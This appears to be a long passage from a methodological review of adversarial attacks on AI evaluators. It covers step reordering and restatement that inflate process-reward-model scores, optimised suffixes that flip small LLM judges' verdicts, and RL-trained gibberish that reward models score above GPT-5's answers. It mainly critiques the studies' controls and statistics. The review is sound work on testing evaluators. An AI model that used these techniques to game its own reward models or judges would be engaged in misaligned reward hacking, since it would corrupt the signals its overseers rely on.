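| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.434 | 0.089 (47.6%) | 0.035 (21.5%) | 0.015 (13.9%) |
| RLHFlow-PRM | 0.100 | −0.059 (1.9%) | −0.014 (1.4%) | 0.002 (2.8%) |
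| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM | 0.412 | 0.048 (11.8%) | 0.115 (30.2%) | 0.020 (9.5%) |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 0.395 | 0.093 (38.8%) | 0.049 (15.1%) | 0.010 (8.1%) |
| Llama-3-8B critic | 0.340 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.006 |

A correlation of 0.381 is modest. If there are equal numbers of correct and wrong chains and their scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen correct chain outscores a randomly chosen wrong one about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Reordering lowers this to 63%, and restated steps lower it to 64%.

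The PRMs have different weaknesses. Math-Shepherd and Skywork were hurt most by reordering, while Qwen and DeepSeek were hurt most by restated steps. RLHFlow looks robust because its scores had little relation to correctness to begin with, so its correlation had little room to fall (it rose under two of the edits). The critic's correlation fell by at most 0.014. The critic can only answer 0 or 1, so a small shift in its judgement has no effect unless it flips the answer. Shihab and colleagues warn against reading this as a general advantage of critics over PRMs.

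The two measures can differ on which result is worse. Restating steps reduced Math-Shepherd's correlation more than Qwen's, but it inflated less than half as large a share of Math-Shepherd's chains. Math-Shepherd's scores fell by 0.027 on average. If the paper's example is typical, with two restatements for every three steps, the restatements scored about 0.07 below the original steps. The edit therefore made Math-Shepherd's scores less informative without generally raising them, so an attacker seeking higher scores would gain little from it.

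For Qwen, restated steps lowered the correlation by 0.108 on GSM8K, compared with 0.089 over all the chains. Shihab and colleagues attribute this to GSM8K's shorter solutions, in which each inserted step carries more weight. If so, inserted filler should also harm a short solution more than a long one.

### The filler comparison

Neutral filler lowered Math-Shepherd's correlation by 0.012 ± 0.005. Shihab and colleagues call this statistically insignificant, but the interval runs from 0.007 to 0.017, which excludes zero. If the ± gives a 95% interval, as elsewhere in the paper, the evidence for an effect is strong. If it gives a standard error, the effect is 2.4 standard errors from zero, which is significant at the 5% level. The interval may be somewhat too narrow, because the 2,000 MATH-500 chains share 500 problems and a bootstrap that treats them as independent overstates the precision.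 However, it would have to be about 2.4 times as wide to include zero.

Confidence phrases reduce Math-Shepherd's correlation by 0.011 ± 0.004, the same small effect as irrelevant filler. They also leave the average score almost unchanged, at −0.003. Without the filler comparison, a reader would see a reliable fall in correlation and might conclude that Math-Shepherd has a weakness for confident language.

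*PRMBENCH* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025), the source of 945 of the retained chains, measures how well models detect different kinds of faulty step. Open-source PRMs averaged 64.2 on false statements made with great confidence and 61.5 on ordinary false statements. The two sets contain different items, so the small difference means little, but confident wording did not obviously make errors harder to catch. Skywork might be an exception in *EST-PRM*, with a fall of 0.020 ± 0.006 under confidence phrases, but there is no filler figure for Skywork to compare this with.

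The case for restated steps is stronger, because 0.128 is far above 0.012. But the comparison is fair only if the filler and the restatements came in equal amounts, and Shihab and colleagues don't specify the filler's length, number or placement. In a mean over steps, amount matters a great deal. Leaving out a constant factor, which doesn't affect the correlation, the edited score is

S + (k/n) × r

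The inserted sentences therefore act as noise in proportion to k/n. Suppose a ten-step solution gets one sentence of filler in one condition and ten restatements in the other. If all the inserted sentences in a chain tend to get the same score, the restatements produce ten times as much noise as the filler. If their scores are independent, some of the noise averages out and the ratio is about 3.2. Applying the noise theorem to the reported correlations gives a ratio of about 4.4, which lies between these two. The difference in the number of inserted sentences could therefore account for the whole gap, even if Math-Shepherd treated restatements and filler alike. If the experimenters attached the filler to existing steps, it added no new steps to the mean and would produce even less noise.

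In earlier work, three of the same researchers matched their edits more tightly. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) tests whether a model's answers earn high marks for their content or their format. One set of edits changed the format while keeping the content, and another did the reverse. The format edits kept the token count within 5% of the original. Each score was an average over five versions, and automatic checks compared the meaning of the edited text with that of the original. When format edits failed these checks, the method's false-positive rate rose from 6.2% to 18.3%. A filler control for restated steps could use the same approach, with one irrelevant sentence of equal length wherever the attack inserts a restatement.

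A filler figure would be most useful for Qwen, because restated steps inflated the scores of nearly half its chains, the highest rate in the study. Qwen may specifically reward summaries of earlier work, or it may give a good score to any harmless sentence, in which case filler would raise the average too. Song and colleagues' results make the second explanation plausible. The same PRM scored 49.0 at detecting redundant steps, against 80.2 for people, although its overall score of 65.5 was among the best for open-source PRMs. If it rarely penalizes redundant steps, it may not penalize filler either.

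PRMBench also complicates the claim that restating steps preserves labels. Song and colleagues agree that redundancy doesn't change whether a solution is correct, but they still count it as a fault that a PRM should detect. By their standard, a PRM is right to lower its score for a chain full of restatements. Raising the score would be an error by either standard, so score inflation is better evidence of a weakness here than a fall in correlation.

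### How much noise would explain the results

The noise theorem can be run backwards. Given the correlation before and after an edit, it yields the amount of noise that would produce the fall:

noise = √((old correlation / new correlation)² − 1)

The result is in units of the standard deviation of the original scores. For Math-Shepherd:

| Edit | Fall in correlation | New correlation | Implied noise |
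|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence phrases | 0.011 | 0.370 | 0.25 |
| Neutral filler | 0.012 | 0.369 | 0.26 |
| Restated steps | 0.128 | 0.253 | 1.13 |
| Reordering | 0.152 | 0.229 | 1.33 |

To explain the whole effect of reordering, the noise would have to vary about a third more than the original scores do. That is a lot, but not absurd for a PRM whose scores were already only loosely related to correctness. If the original correlation is held fixed, the reported interval for the fall implies noise that varies between about 1.0 and 1.7 times as much as the original scores.

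Comparing falls in correlation also exaggerates the difference in how much the edits disturb the scores. In the table, reordering lowered the correlation almost 13 times as much as filler, but the implied noise is only about five times as large. When noise is small, the fall grows with its square, so an edit that disturbs the scores half as much causes only about a quarter of the fall. A weak control can therefore appear to have no effect.

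None of this proves that reordering merely confuses Math-Shepherd, because raising the scores of wrong chains could lower the correlation by the same amount. Suppose the edit added no noise but raised those scores until the gap between the average correct chain and the average wrong one shrank by 40%, with the overall spread of scores unchanged. The correlation would still drop from 0.381 to 0.229. This would help an attacker, since wrong answers would score closer to right ones.

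The average scores of correct and wrong chains, before and after the edit, would help distinguish a directional effect from noise. Shihab and colleagues come closest to this with a plot of Math-Shepherd's scores. They say the scores of wrong chains drift upward after reordering, while those of correct chains stay roughly the same. That would be evidence of a directional effect. But they also say the plot is exactly what the noise theorem predicts, which can't be right, because the theorem assumes that the disturbance is unrelated to correctness. A drift that affects only wrong chains depends on correctness and lowers the covariance.

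Their description of the scores before the edit is also puzzling. They say that correct and wrong chains form well-separated groups, but with equal numbers of each and normally distributed scores, a correlation of 0.381 would put the two averages only about 0.8 standard deviations apart, and about two thirds of the distributions would overlap. The plot may show a real shift, but the averages would be better evidence than the plot's shape.

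### Inflation without a direction

The inflation rate counts only rises in score, but noise with no upward bias also produces rises. Suppose a chain scores 0.5 and an edit adds normally distributed noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The chain counts as inflated if its score rises by more than 0.05, or half a standard deviation, which happens 31% of the time. That is close to the 32.8% reported for Math-Shepherd under reordering.

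An equal share of chains, 31%, would have their scores fall by more than 10%, but the inflation rate doesn't count them. As with flipped verdicts, the remedy is to report changes in both directions, in this case the rate of large falls alongside the rate of large rises.

Reordering raised Math-Shepherd's average score by 0.021 ± 0.007, which is some sign of an upward push. This shift is small compared with the noise in the example. Adding it to noise of 0.1 would put the rises at 39% and the falls at 24%. The actual size of the noise is unknown, so these figures only illustrate how a modest upward drift would affect the two rates.

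Because the 10% threshold is relative, the rate also depends on a chain's original score. Under the same noise of 0.1, a chain with a score of 0.2 becomes inflated 42% of the time, and a chain with a score of 0.8 only 21% of the time. Wrong chains tend to have lower scores, so noise applied equally to all chains will appear to favour the wrong ones. A PRM with low scores overall will likewise appear more exploitable than one with high scores. A chain that scores above about 0.91 can't become inflated, because scores are capped at 1.

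Noise that is as likely to raise a score as to lower it can't inflate more than half of all chains, and no rate in the study is above 50%. Qwen's 47.6% under restated steps comes close and is the hardest to attribute to noise. Normally distributed noise around a score of 0.5 would need a standard deviation of about 0.83 to produce that rate, which is too wide for a scale from 0 to 1, though chains with very low scores would need much less. But the fall in Qwen's correlation implies less noise than in Math-Shepherd's case (about 0.76 standard deviations of its original scores), and Qwen's inflation rate is more than twice as high. If any result in *EST-PRM* reflects a consistent upward bias, it is probably this one.

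Shihab and colleagues also tried to detect edited chains. Their best method for Math-Shepherd takes the lower of the PRM's and the critic's scores for an edited chain and flags the chain if that score exceeds the PRM's original score by a set margin. It flagged 34% of reordered chains and 19% of chains with restated steps, and wrongly flagged 5–6% of honest ones. Here too a control is missing. Chains with filler would have been a useful control, because if the method flagged them as often as the attacked chains, it would be detecting edits in general.

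Another method is supposed to abstain when a score falls outside the normal range, but it detected no attacks. The team explains that the attacked scores stayed within the range of honest ones. However, the rule as printed abstains only when a score is unusually low, so it could not have detected an inflated score.

### When a random order is a wrong order

Filler is a poor control for reordering because it lengthens the chain without changing the order of the steps, while reordering changes only the order. The random-reordering control rightly keeps the same length and steps, but most random orders break the argument.

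*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), which proposes a way to train PRMs, counts a step as erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from the earlier steps. Each label covers everything up to and including a step, rather than the step alone. Suppose a random order puts "a + b = 10" first, before the solution has given a or b a value. The statement no longer follows from anything, so the first step is an error, and the label for each later step also reflects it. The PRM should give the chain a low score even though the wording of every step is unchanged and the final answer is still 10.

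A perfect PRM of this kind would fail the control. It would give low scores to nearly every scrambled chain, including those with correct answers, so its scores would barely correlate with the original labels. A large fall in correlation under random reordering might therefore mean that unfamiliar input disrupts the PRM's scoring, or that its scores closely track the logic. A small fall would be more informative and more worrying, since it would suggest that the scores depend little on whether one step follows from another.

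Valid orders quickly become rare as solutions get longer. *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) measures this with a Topological Freedom Index, the number of orders that respect all dependencies divided by the number of possible orders. For the three-step example, it is 2 out of 6. A nine-step solution made of two independent four-step chains and a last step that combines them has 70 valid orders out of 362,880, so a random shuffle would preserve the logic about once in 5,000 attempts. He and colleagues found that about half of the solutions in FOLIO, a set of logic problems, had an index of at most 0.1. In RuleTaker, which has looser arguments, 44% were above 0.9.

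He and colleagues also trained three language models on solutions with the steps in valid random orders, and again on solutions with the steps shuffled freely. On FOLIO questions with shuffled premises, free shuffling lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 76.9% to 69.2% and Llama-2-13B's from 73.9% to 69.2%, while Mistral-7B's barely changed. The losses were mostly smaller on RuleTaker and on LogicNLI, another set with looser arguments. These models were learning to solve problems, and a PRM, which scores solutions, may react differently. Still, the results suggest that free shuffling damages the content of a solution as well as its order.

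Reordering steps can justify a different score even when the new order is valid, depending on what a PRM's scores mean. Wang and colleagues define a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To label Math-Shepherd's training data, they had a language model complete each partial solution eight times and marked the latest step as good if at least one completion reached the right answer. Under this definition, a PRM partly estimates how hard the rest of the problem is.

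Suppose a solution has an easy step, a hard step that doesn't depend on it, and a final step that combines the two. The completing model gets the hard step right one time in twenty and always gets the others right. After the easy step alone, the chance that at least one of eight completions succeeds is about 34%. Once the hard step is in place, success is certain. With the easy step first, the ideal scores are therefore 0.34, 1 and 1, for a mean of 0.78. With the hard step first, all three are 1. Swapping the two independent steps raises the mean by 28%, and *EST-PRM* would count the chain as inflated even though the PRM made no mistake.

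### Choosing among valid orders

A better control would choose a valid order at random. It would keep the steps, length and logic the same, and change only whether the PRM's scores are used to choose the order. It would also account for the effect in the last example, because a random valid order sometimes puts the hard step first. If random valid orders changed Math-Shepherd's scores as much as the guided ones did, the PRM would simply be sensitive to order. A larger change under the guided orders would show that an attacker can exploit that sensitivity.

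The control should also match how far the steps move. The usual measure is Kendall's τ, the number of step pairs still in their original relative order minus the number reversed, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for an unchanged order, −1 for a complete reversal and about 0 on average for a random shuffle. Moving the last of ten steps to the front reverses 9 of the 45 pairs and gives a τ of 0.6, so a random shuffle disturbs the order far more than the guided edit does. *CRoS* (2026), a training method that scrambles reasoning steps, keeps only permutations whose τ is below a threshold, so that they disrupt the original order enough. A control for guided reordering could instead keep only shuffles whose τ is close to the attack's.

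Part of this comparison may be possible with the existing data. Reversing the steps as far as their dependencies allow doesn't use the PRM's scores, but moving the best-scoring step to the front or back does. Shihab and colleagues report a single figure for all three reorderings. Separate figures would show roughly how much using the scores adds to the effect, although a reversal usually moves more steps. They might also show an effect of direction that pooling hides. If a PRM gives extra credit for a strong opening, its score should rise when the best step moves to the front and fall when that step moves to the back. Pooling these two changes would make them look like noise even though each is predictable.

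Choosing valid orders at random would still depend on the program that decides which orders are valid, and that program makes mistakes. Shihab and colleagues had human experts check a sample of 500 chains without knowing which edit each chain had received or how the PRM had scored it.

| Edit | Final answer preserved | Reasoning preserved | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restated steps | 99.2% | 96.4% | 3.6% |
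| Reordering | 94.1% | 88.7% | 11.3% |
| Confidence phrases | 99.8% | 98.9% | 1.1% |

Tracking variables evidently misses some dependencies. For example, a step that begins by doubling "this result" relies on the previous step without naming a variable. The share of preserved answers is also below 100%, although the paper states that every edit preserves the final answer by construction.

Shihab and colleagues say they filtered out the invalid chains, but their numbers don't quite match. If 11.3% of reorderings were invalid across all 5,000 chains, there should have been about 565 of them. The filter removed only 313 chains, including those the software could not parse, so about 250 invalid reorderings, or about 5% of the final set, may have remained. These can't explain much of the result, because even if the PRM's scores for them had carried no information about correctness, the correlation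 would have fallen by only about 0.02, and the study reports a drop of 0.152.

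## Random and shuffled suffixes in an attack on a judge

Shuffling the attacker's text is a safer control than shuffling the steps of a solution, because it leaves the answer intact, whereas reordering the steps can make a valid argument invalid. Maloyan and colleagues tested two LLM judges with shuffled attack text and with random text of the same length. Both controls flipped very few verdicts, while the optimised text flipped almost a third, so strange text in general does not explain the attack's success on these judges. It is harder to tell what the attack lost when its text was shuffled, because shuffling tokens breaks up words as well as changing their order.

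### The attack and its controls

The judges were Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Falcon3-3B-Instruct, two open models with three billion parameters each. They compared pairs of answers, labelled A and B, from MT-Bench, a set of questions with human verdicts on which answer is better. The attack appends a suffix to the losing answer, B.

The judge assigns a probability to each verdict, and the main attack looks for the suffix that maximises

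P(B) − P(A)

If the judge gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2, B's probability minus A's is −0.6, and the verdict flips once this difference rises above zero. The search starts with random tokens and improves the suffix one token at a time. A variant targets the judge's written explanation by looking for suffixes that make approving words more likely and critical words less likely. It also takes the probability of verdict B into account.

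The search starts with a random string, so the random control roughly measures the optimiser's starting point. The shuffled control puts the tokens of successful suffixes in random order. The team also tried hand-written appeals to choose B and JudgeDeceiver, an earlier attack that they describe as using universal templates instead of fitting a suffix to each pair. The table gives the share of attempts in which the verdict flipped to B.

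| Text added to the losing answer | Qwen2.5-3B | Falcon3-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Random text | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Successful suffixes, tokens shuffled | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| Hand-written persuasion | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Suffix optimised for the explanation | 15.2% | 16.7% |
| JudgeDeceiver | 22.8% | 24.1% |
| Suffix optimised for the verdict | 31.2% | 32.4% |

The same algorithm produced both kinds of optimised suffix, but the kind aimed at the explanation worked only half as often as the other. If any optimiser's output were strange enough to confuse the judges, both kinds should have worked about equally often.

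Length doesn't seem to matter much either. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and found almost no correlation between the verdict and the difference in the answers' lengths (about 0.01 at most). The low rates for random text fit that result. But the control covers only losing answers, which still lose if random text makes them worse. Any confusion would show up among the winning answers, which the control leaves out.

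### Dividing up the 31.2%

The same subtraction as in the invented example splits the attack's success into three parts:

| Part | Calculation for Qwen | Qwen2.5-3B | Falcon3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence of added text, with noise | 1.2 | 1.2 points | 1.5 points |
| Choice of tokens | 2.8 − 1.2 | 1.6 points | 1.6 points |
| Order of tokens | 31.2 − 2.8 | 28.4 points | 29.3 points |
| Total | | 31.2 points | 32.4 points |

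By this calculation, order accounts for about 90% of the attack's success on both models. Presence and noise share a row because the study did not rerun the unedited pairs.

The subtraction assumes that all three rates come from the same pairs of answers. They may not, because the shuffled control used only suffixes that had worked, and Maloyan and colleagues don't specify which pairs it was tried on. Suppose there were 1,000 pairs, of which the attack flipped 312 and random text flipped 12. If the shuffled suffixes were tried on the 312 pairs they came from, 2.8% means about 9 flips. Those 312 are presumably the pairs that flip most easily, so they might include all 12 that random text flipped. Random text would then have a rate of 3.8% on those pairs, and the subtraction would give the choice of tokens a negative contribution. The contribution of order is large either way, since the attack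 worked on all 312 pairs and its shuffled version on only 9.

The paper reports no sample sizes or confidence intervals, which also matters mainly for the small difference. If the conditions are treated as independent samples, with 50 attempts in each, the 95% interval for the 28.4-point difference would run from about 15 to 42 points. For the 1.6-point difference, the interval would exclude zero only with about 590 attempts or more in each condition. The same 1.6-point difference appeared in both models, which is mild evidence that it is real.

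The 28.4 points attributed to order may not be due to order alone, since a token may matter in one order and not in another. A shuffled suffix could do no better than a random one even if the attack depended on those particular tokens.

The complementary test keeps the order and changes the tokens. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, ran it on ten-token prompts that a similar optimiser had found to make a language model write a particular continuation. They first removed any tokens that made no difference, then tried 10,000 common tokens in place of each remaining one. For half of the positions, 15 or fewer replacements left the output unchanged. The choice of tokens in such strings can therefore matter a great deal once the order is fixed, even if a shuffle makes it look unimportant.

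### What a token shuffle destroys

Language models split text into tokens, and many words consist of several. After a random shuffle of L tokens, the chance that a given token is still directly followed by its original neighbour is 1/L, so a two-token word in a 20-token suffix stays intact one time in twenty. If the experimenter turns the shuffled tokens back into text, the judge may also split that text into different tokens.

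Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, measured how much this can matter. They gave language models their own reasoning on competition mathematics problems, scrambled it in various ways, and made the models state the answer at once. The results for OLMo-3.1-32B were:

| Reasoning supplied | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original | 78.0% |
| Words shuffled | 77.7% |
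| Tokens shuffled | 1.3% |
| Random tokens | 0% |

If the token shuffle were the only control, the subtraction would attribute 76.7 of the 78 points to order. The word shuffle shows that word order accounted for only 0.3 points. Nearly all the rest depended on keeping words and numbers whole.

Other cases were less extreme. Shuffling the words lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy from 91.3% to 62.2%, and lowered OLMo's accuracy on programming problems from 55.9% to 0.25%. Finding an answer in a long chain of reasoning is also very different from judging an answer with a short suffix. But the mathematics result has the same pattern as the judge study, with a high rate for the original, a very low one for the token shuffle and an even lower one for random tokens. The obvious reading of the mathematics result would have been wrong. Maloyan and colleagues could settle the question for their judges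 by shuffling whole words.

Optimised strings often contain fragments that don't form words, so their short-range structure may differ from that of ordinary text. When Rakotonirina and colleagues shuffled their prompts, the overlap between the new and original outputs fell to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Keeping the last token in place, which most influences what the model writes next, raised it only to 0.06. The team suspects that the prompts contain short sequences that need to stay together. When two neighbouring tokens also appeared as a pair in the training text, in either order, the prompt had them in the more common order 60.5% of the time, which is weak evidence of natural local order.

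Ordinary sentences did no better in the same experiment, with an overlap of 0.02 after shuffling. A sharp drop in overlap after shuffling is therefore not evidence that a string is adversarial. The measure is also strict because it compares the wording of whole continuations, and a judge's verdict might stay the same under a disturbance that changes every word of a continuation.

Earlier comparisons of optimised and natural prompts gave mixed results. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts* (2023), Ishibashi, Bollegala and colleagues shuffled prompts for a task of judging whether one text follows from another. On one dataset, accuracy fell from 68.3% to 54.2% with machine-learnt prompts and from 95.1% to 92.7% with hand-written ones. However, the researchers had also trained the model itself on the task in the hand-written condition, so it may have needed the prompt less. *Can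 discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* (2023) likewise reports a large drop whenever optimised prompts were shuffled. According to Rakotonirina and colleagues, *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) found optimised prompts more, less or equally sensitive to shuffling, depending on the model family.

### Models that ignore word order

Shuffling a suffix can separate the effect of token order from the effect of vocabulary only if the judge responds to order. If a judge treated text as an unordered bag of tokens, a shuffled suffix would work exactly as well as the original. An experimenter might then conclude that the attack relied on a few persuasive words, even though this judge could not have responded to word order in any attack.

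This is a real possibility for some models and tasks. In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) studied models that read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They scrambled the words of both sentences in 100 different ways, with no word left in its original position. RoBERTa-large, a standard model at the time, gave the correct label to at least one scrambled version of 98.7% of the examples in MNLI, a large collection of such pairs. This is the paper's best-known figure, but a model that guessed at random among the three labels would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 tries.

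The average is more informative. RoBERTa kept the correct label on 70.7% of the scrambled versions of examples it had originally got right. A pure bag-of-words model would have kept it on all of them, and random guessing would have given 33%, so RoBERTa was partly insensitive to word order. Two human experts labelled scrambled pairs that RoBERTa had got right, and were correct on only 58% and 38% of them.

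Current models are still partly insensitive to word order. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) shuffled the words of the same kind of sentence pairs and measured how much of each model's above-chance accuracy remained. On MNLI, six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, kept between 32% and 52%. Qwen3.8-27B kept 46%, as its accuracy fell from about 89% to 59%, where chance is 33%. On ANLI, whose writers set out to fool strong models, the same six kept only 2–26%.

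The difference between the datasets seems to come from cue words. Many contradictions in MNLI contain a negation, and a shuffled sentence still contains it. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis picked out the examples that a simple word-based classifier could solve from the second sentence alone. Shuffling lowered OLMo 3 32B's score by about 10 points less on those examples than on the rest. A model can depend heavily on word order in one task and much less in another, so a test of order sensitivity has to use the judge's own task.

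Word order appears to matter more in language models' later layers. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares how pairs of models represent the same sentences. Scrambling the words for one model in a pair cut the similarity between the two models' representations from 0.47 to 0.22, while paraphrasing lowered it only to 0.44. In the first layer, scrambled sentences matched almost as well as intact ones.

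In the judge study, the low success rate for shuffled suffixes is evidence that the judges respond to order, because the shuffled suffixes would have kept working if the judges had ignored it. A high rate would have been ambiguous and required a separate test, such as shuffling the words of winning answers to see whether they still won.

Shuffling the hand-written appeals would help either way. If they still flipped about 5% of verdicts, the judges would be responding to persuasive words in any order. If the rate fell to that of random text, ordinary-language appeals would have to be intelligible to work, and the collapse of the optimised suffixes when shuffled would show that they depend on word order as ordinary messages do.

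### An attack on the answer or on the letter

Maloyan and colleagues did not swap the positions of the answers, but they suggest doing so in later work. The attack maximises the probability of verdict B. A suffix can raise that probability by making the judge favour the answer that contains it, or by making the judge more likely to write "B" whatever the two answers say. Random and shuffled suffixes would fail in both cases, so they can't be used to determine which one occurred.

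Swapping the answers' positions can show whether a suffix promotes the answer it is attached to or the letter B. If the losing answer and its suffix are moved to position A, a suffix that promotes the answer should still help it win, but one that promotes the letter would help the rival. If the positions were random, a suffix that promotes the letter would work only when the attacked answer was in position B, and its success rate would fall from 31.2% to about 16%.

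Small judges often have strong position preferences. Swapping the answers should reverse the judgement, but *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that it failed to do so in 44.4% of pairs for a four-billion-parameter Qwen model and in 76.2% for Llama3-8B-Instruct. Such a preference can be very stable. Among the 21 judges Norman and colleagues tested, Qwen 3 8B had the largest position bias, choosing one position about 69% of the time, and its verdicts on repeated runs had a reliability above 0.95.

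A stable preference for position A would also keep the flip rate low in the controls. The judge would keep choosing A when random text appeared in B, so the experimenter would record almost no flips, however poorly the judge compared the answers. Damaged input can create such a preference. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed all the nouns from MNLI, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of the pairs, up from 52%. If random text similarly pushed the 3-billion-parameter judges toward A, the control would not detect it, because they were already choosing A.

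We don't yet know whether larger judges would resist the same attack, but size alone doesn't make a judge insensitive to answer order. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports that swapping two answers flipped from 24% (GPT-OSS-120b) to 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1) of forced choices, depending on the judge. Some of these flips may be noise, so a swap test also needs a control that repeats the query unchanged. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), which tests models that judge edited images, includes this control. The judge qwen3.5 reversed 60.9% of its verdicts after a swap and 10.5% after an identical query.

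The same two checks could be applied to the attack on the two small judges without new optimisation. The experimenters could run each unedited pair twice in both orders, then attach the existing suffixes to the same answers in position A. Swapping positions would show whether the 31.2% reflects a shift towards the answer itself or towards its letter label. It would not make the comparison with the controls fair, because the optimiser tried many candidates for each suffix and the controls involved no search.

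## Meaningless token strings that reward models score highly

In Maloyan and colleagues' judge study, the attack may have beaten random suffixes partly because it had many tries. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* has a larger imbalance of the same kind, since its attacker trains for 1,500 steps while its control text is simply drawn at random. But extra draws could hardly close the gap in scores. A leading reward model scores the attacker's meaningless text about twice as high as GPT-5's answers and gives random text of the same length a negative score. It is less clear whether the random text resembles the attack closely enough to show what the reward model is responding to.

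### An attacker with a scrambled dictionary

A language model works with token numbers, and its tokenizer maps each number to a piece of text. The attacker in this study is a language model that starts out answering prompts in ordinary language. Before an answer reaches the reward model, a fixed mapping changes what each number stands for, so a normal sentence becomes a jumble of word fragments, code and foreign scripts. The reward model scores the jumble, and reinforcement learning trains the attacker to raise that score, which is the only information the attacker uses.

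The study uses two versions of the mapping. In identity mapping, the attacker and the reward model have different tokenizers, and the reward model decodes the attacker's token numbers with its own dictionary. In random permutation, they share a tokenizer, and the researchers shuffle the dictionary once before training. Despite its name, random permutation is a second attack, not a control, because only the dictionary is random and the attacker can adapt to it throughout training. A shuffled control would randomly reorder the tokens in the finished attack text.

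The targets were two reward models from the same developer. One was built on Llama-3.1-8B and ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, and the other was built on Qwen3-8B and ranked sixth. For each of 100 prompts, the researchers scored eight responses. The table gives mean scores, with the share of responses that beat GPT-5's answer to the same prompt in brackets.

| Response | Llama reward model | Qwen reward model |
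|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answer | +17.48 | +8.12 |
| Uniformly random tokens | −3.42 (0%) | −7.94 (1.0%) |
| Attack, identity mapping | +33.64 (97.6%) | +16.86 (97.9%) |
| Attack, random permutation | +43.78 (100%) | +14.81 (92.9%) |

Developers usually train reward models so that a lead of d points means odds of e^d to one that a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer. On that reading, the identity-mapping attack's 16-point lead over GPT-5 means odds of about ten million to one that a person would prefer the attack's meaningless tokens to GPT-5's answer.

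The effective sample behind these success rates is closer to 100 than 800, because responses to the same prompt nearly always succeed or fail together. With random permutation on the Qwen model, all 743 responses that beat the reference came from 94 prompts, which had 752 responses in total. The 1.0% success rate for random tokens on the same model is probably an artefact of this clustering. It equals eight responses, which a single prompt with a very low-scoring GPT-5 answer would produce.

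### What the random strings rule out

Each control string consists of 2,048 token numbers, drawn with equal probability from the attacker's vocabulary and fed straight to the reward model. The researchers argue that the low scores of these strings rule out the trivial explanation that the reward model gives high scores to anything unlike its training data. If it did, the random strings should have scored well too, since they are just as far from ordinary answers.

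This argument is sound. It also settles the concern that the verifier accepts whatever confuses it, because the verifier marks down random nonsense. The attack had to overcome that tendency.

More random draws wouldn't have changed the result much. On the Llama model, the best of the eight random strings for a prompt averaged −2.33, which is 1.09 points above the mean. If scores are normally distributed, the best of eight lies about 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so the standard deviation is about 0.77 points. By that estimate, the average GPT-5 answer is 27 standard deviations above the average random string, and the best of 30,000 random strings would score only around zero.

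But scores may have a longer upper tail than a normal distribution. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that if a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are not very rare, training can produce enormous reward without improving the text, even with a penalty for straying from the original model. To check for heavy tails in older reward models, they scored 30,000 strings of 1,024 uniformly random tokens. For Starling 7B, the scores had a slight right skew, heavier tails than a normal distribution and one outlier, though another test was consistent with a light tail.

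Kwa and colleagues also ran an optimiser, because random sampling is an inefficient way to find extreme scores. The best sequence it found on Starling scored about 2.2, which they call small. On that model, neither method produced anything like the gibberish result. A control for an optimised attack should still report its highest scores as well as its mean, because the attack itself was chosen for its high score.

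### What uniform draws leave out

The random strings match the attack in length but in little else. The researchers describe the attack text as narrow and highly repetitive. On the Llama model, it is mostly reserved tokens, which are vocabulary placeholders that ordinary text doesn't use, mixed with broken string fragments. By contrast, if 2,048 tokens are drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of about 128,000, only about 16 repeat an earlier one.

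The strings given to the Llama model were accidentally somewhat less varied than that. In this case, the attacker's vocabulary has about 152,000 entries and the reward model's has about 128,000, and the study replaces every token ID beyond the end of the reward model's vocabulary with the same token. Roughly 300 tokens in each random string would therefore be identical, but they would be scattered through the string, and the other tokens would rarely repeat.

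Tokens drawn uniformly at random may also tend to score low. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a one-token answer to a question asking for the greatest thing ever in one word. In all ten models, most tokens scored low and a few scored far above the average. In one three-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring token was about six standard deviations above the mean and the lowest was about three below.

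More common words also tended to score higher. This held in eight of the ten models for the "greatest" question, and in five after Christian and colleagues controlled for how positive the words were. A uniform draw is as likely to pick an obscure code fragment as an everyday word, so most of the tokens in it are of the kind that score low. Scores for one-word answers may not carry over to strings of 2,048 tokens. But when the same team searched one model for longer strings with very low scores, many of the strings they found were full of programming fragments, which are also common in uniform draws.

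The untrained attacker is another comparison. The mapping makes its answers meaningless, but they keep the repetitions of normal language because each common word always becomes the same odd token. At the start of training, such answers scored about −17 on the Llama model and −15 on the Qwen model. In a direct test, the untrained attacker's output averaged −18.15, and 1.125% of responses scored higher than the GPT-5 reference. High scores therefore depend on training, not just on the mapping.

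It also shows that scores depend heavily on the kind of nonsense used. On the Llama model, the untrained attacker scored almost 14 points below uniformly random tokens, a gap nearly as large as the attack's lead over GPT-5. An attack therefore can't be compared with a single score for "meaningless input", and some other simple kind of nonsense might score far above these two.

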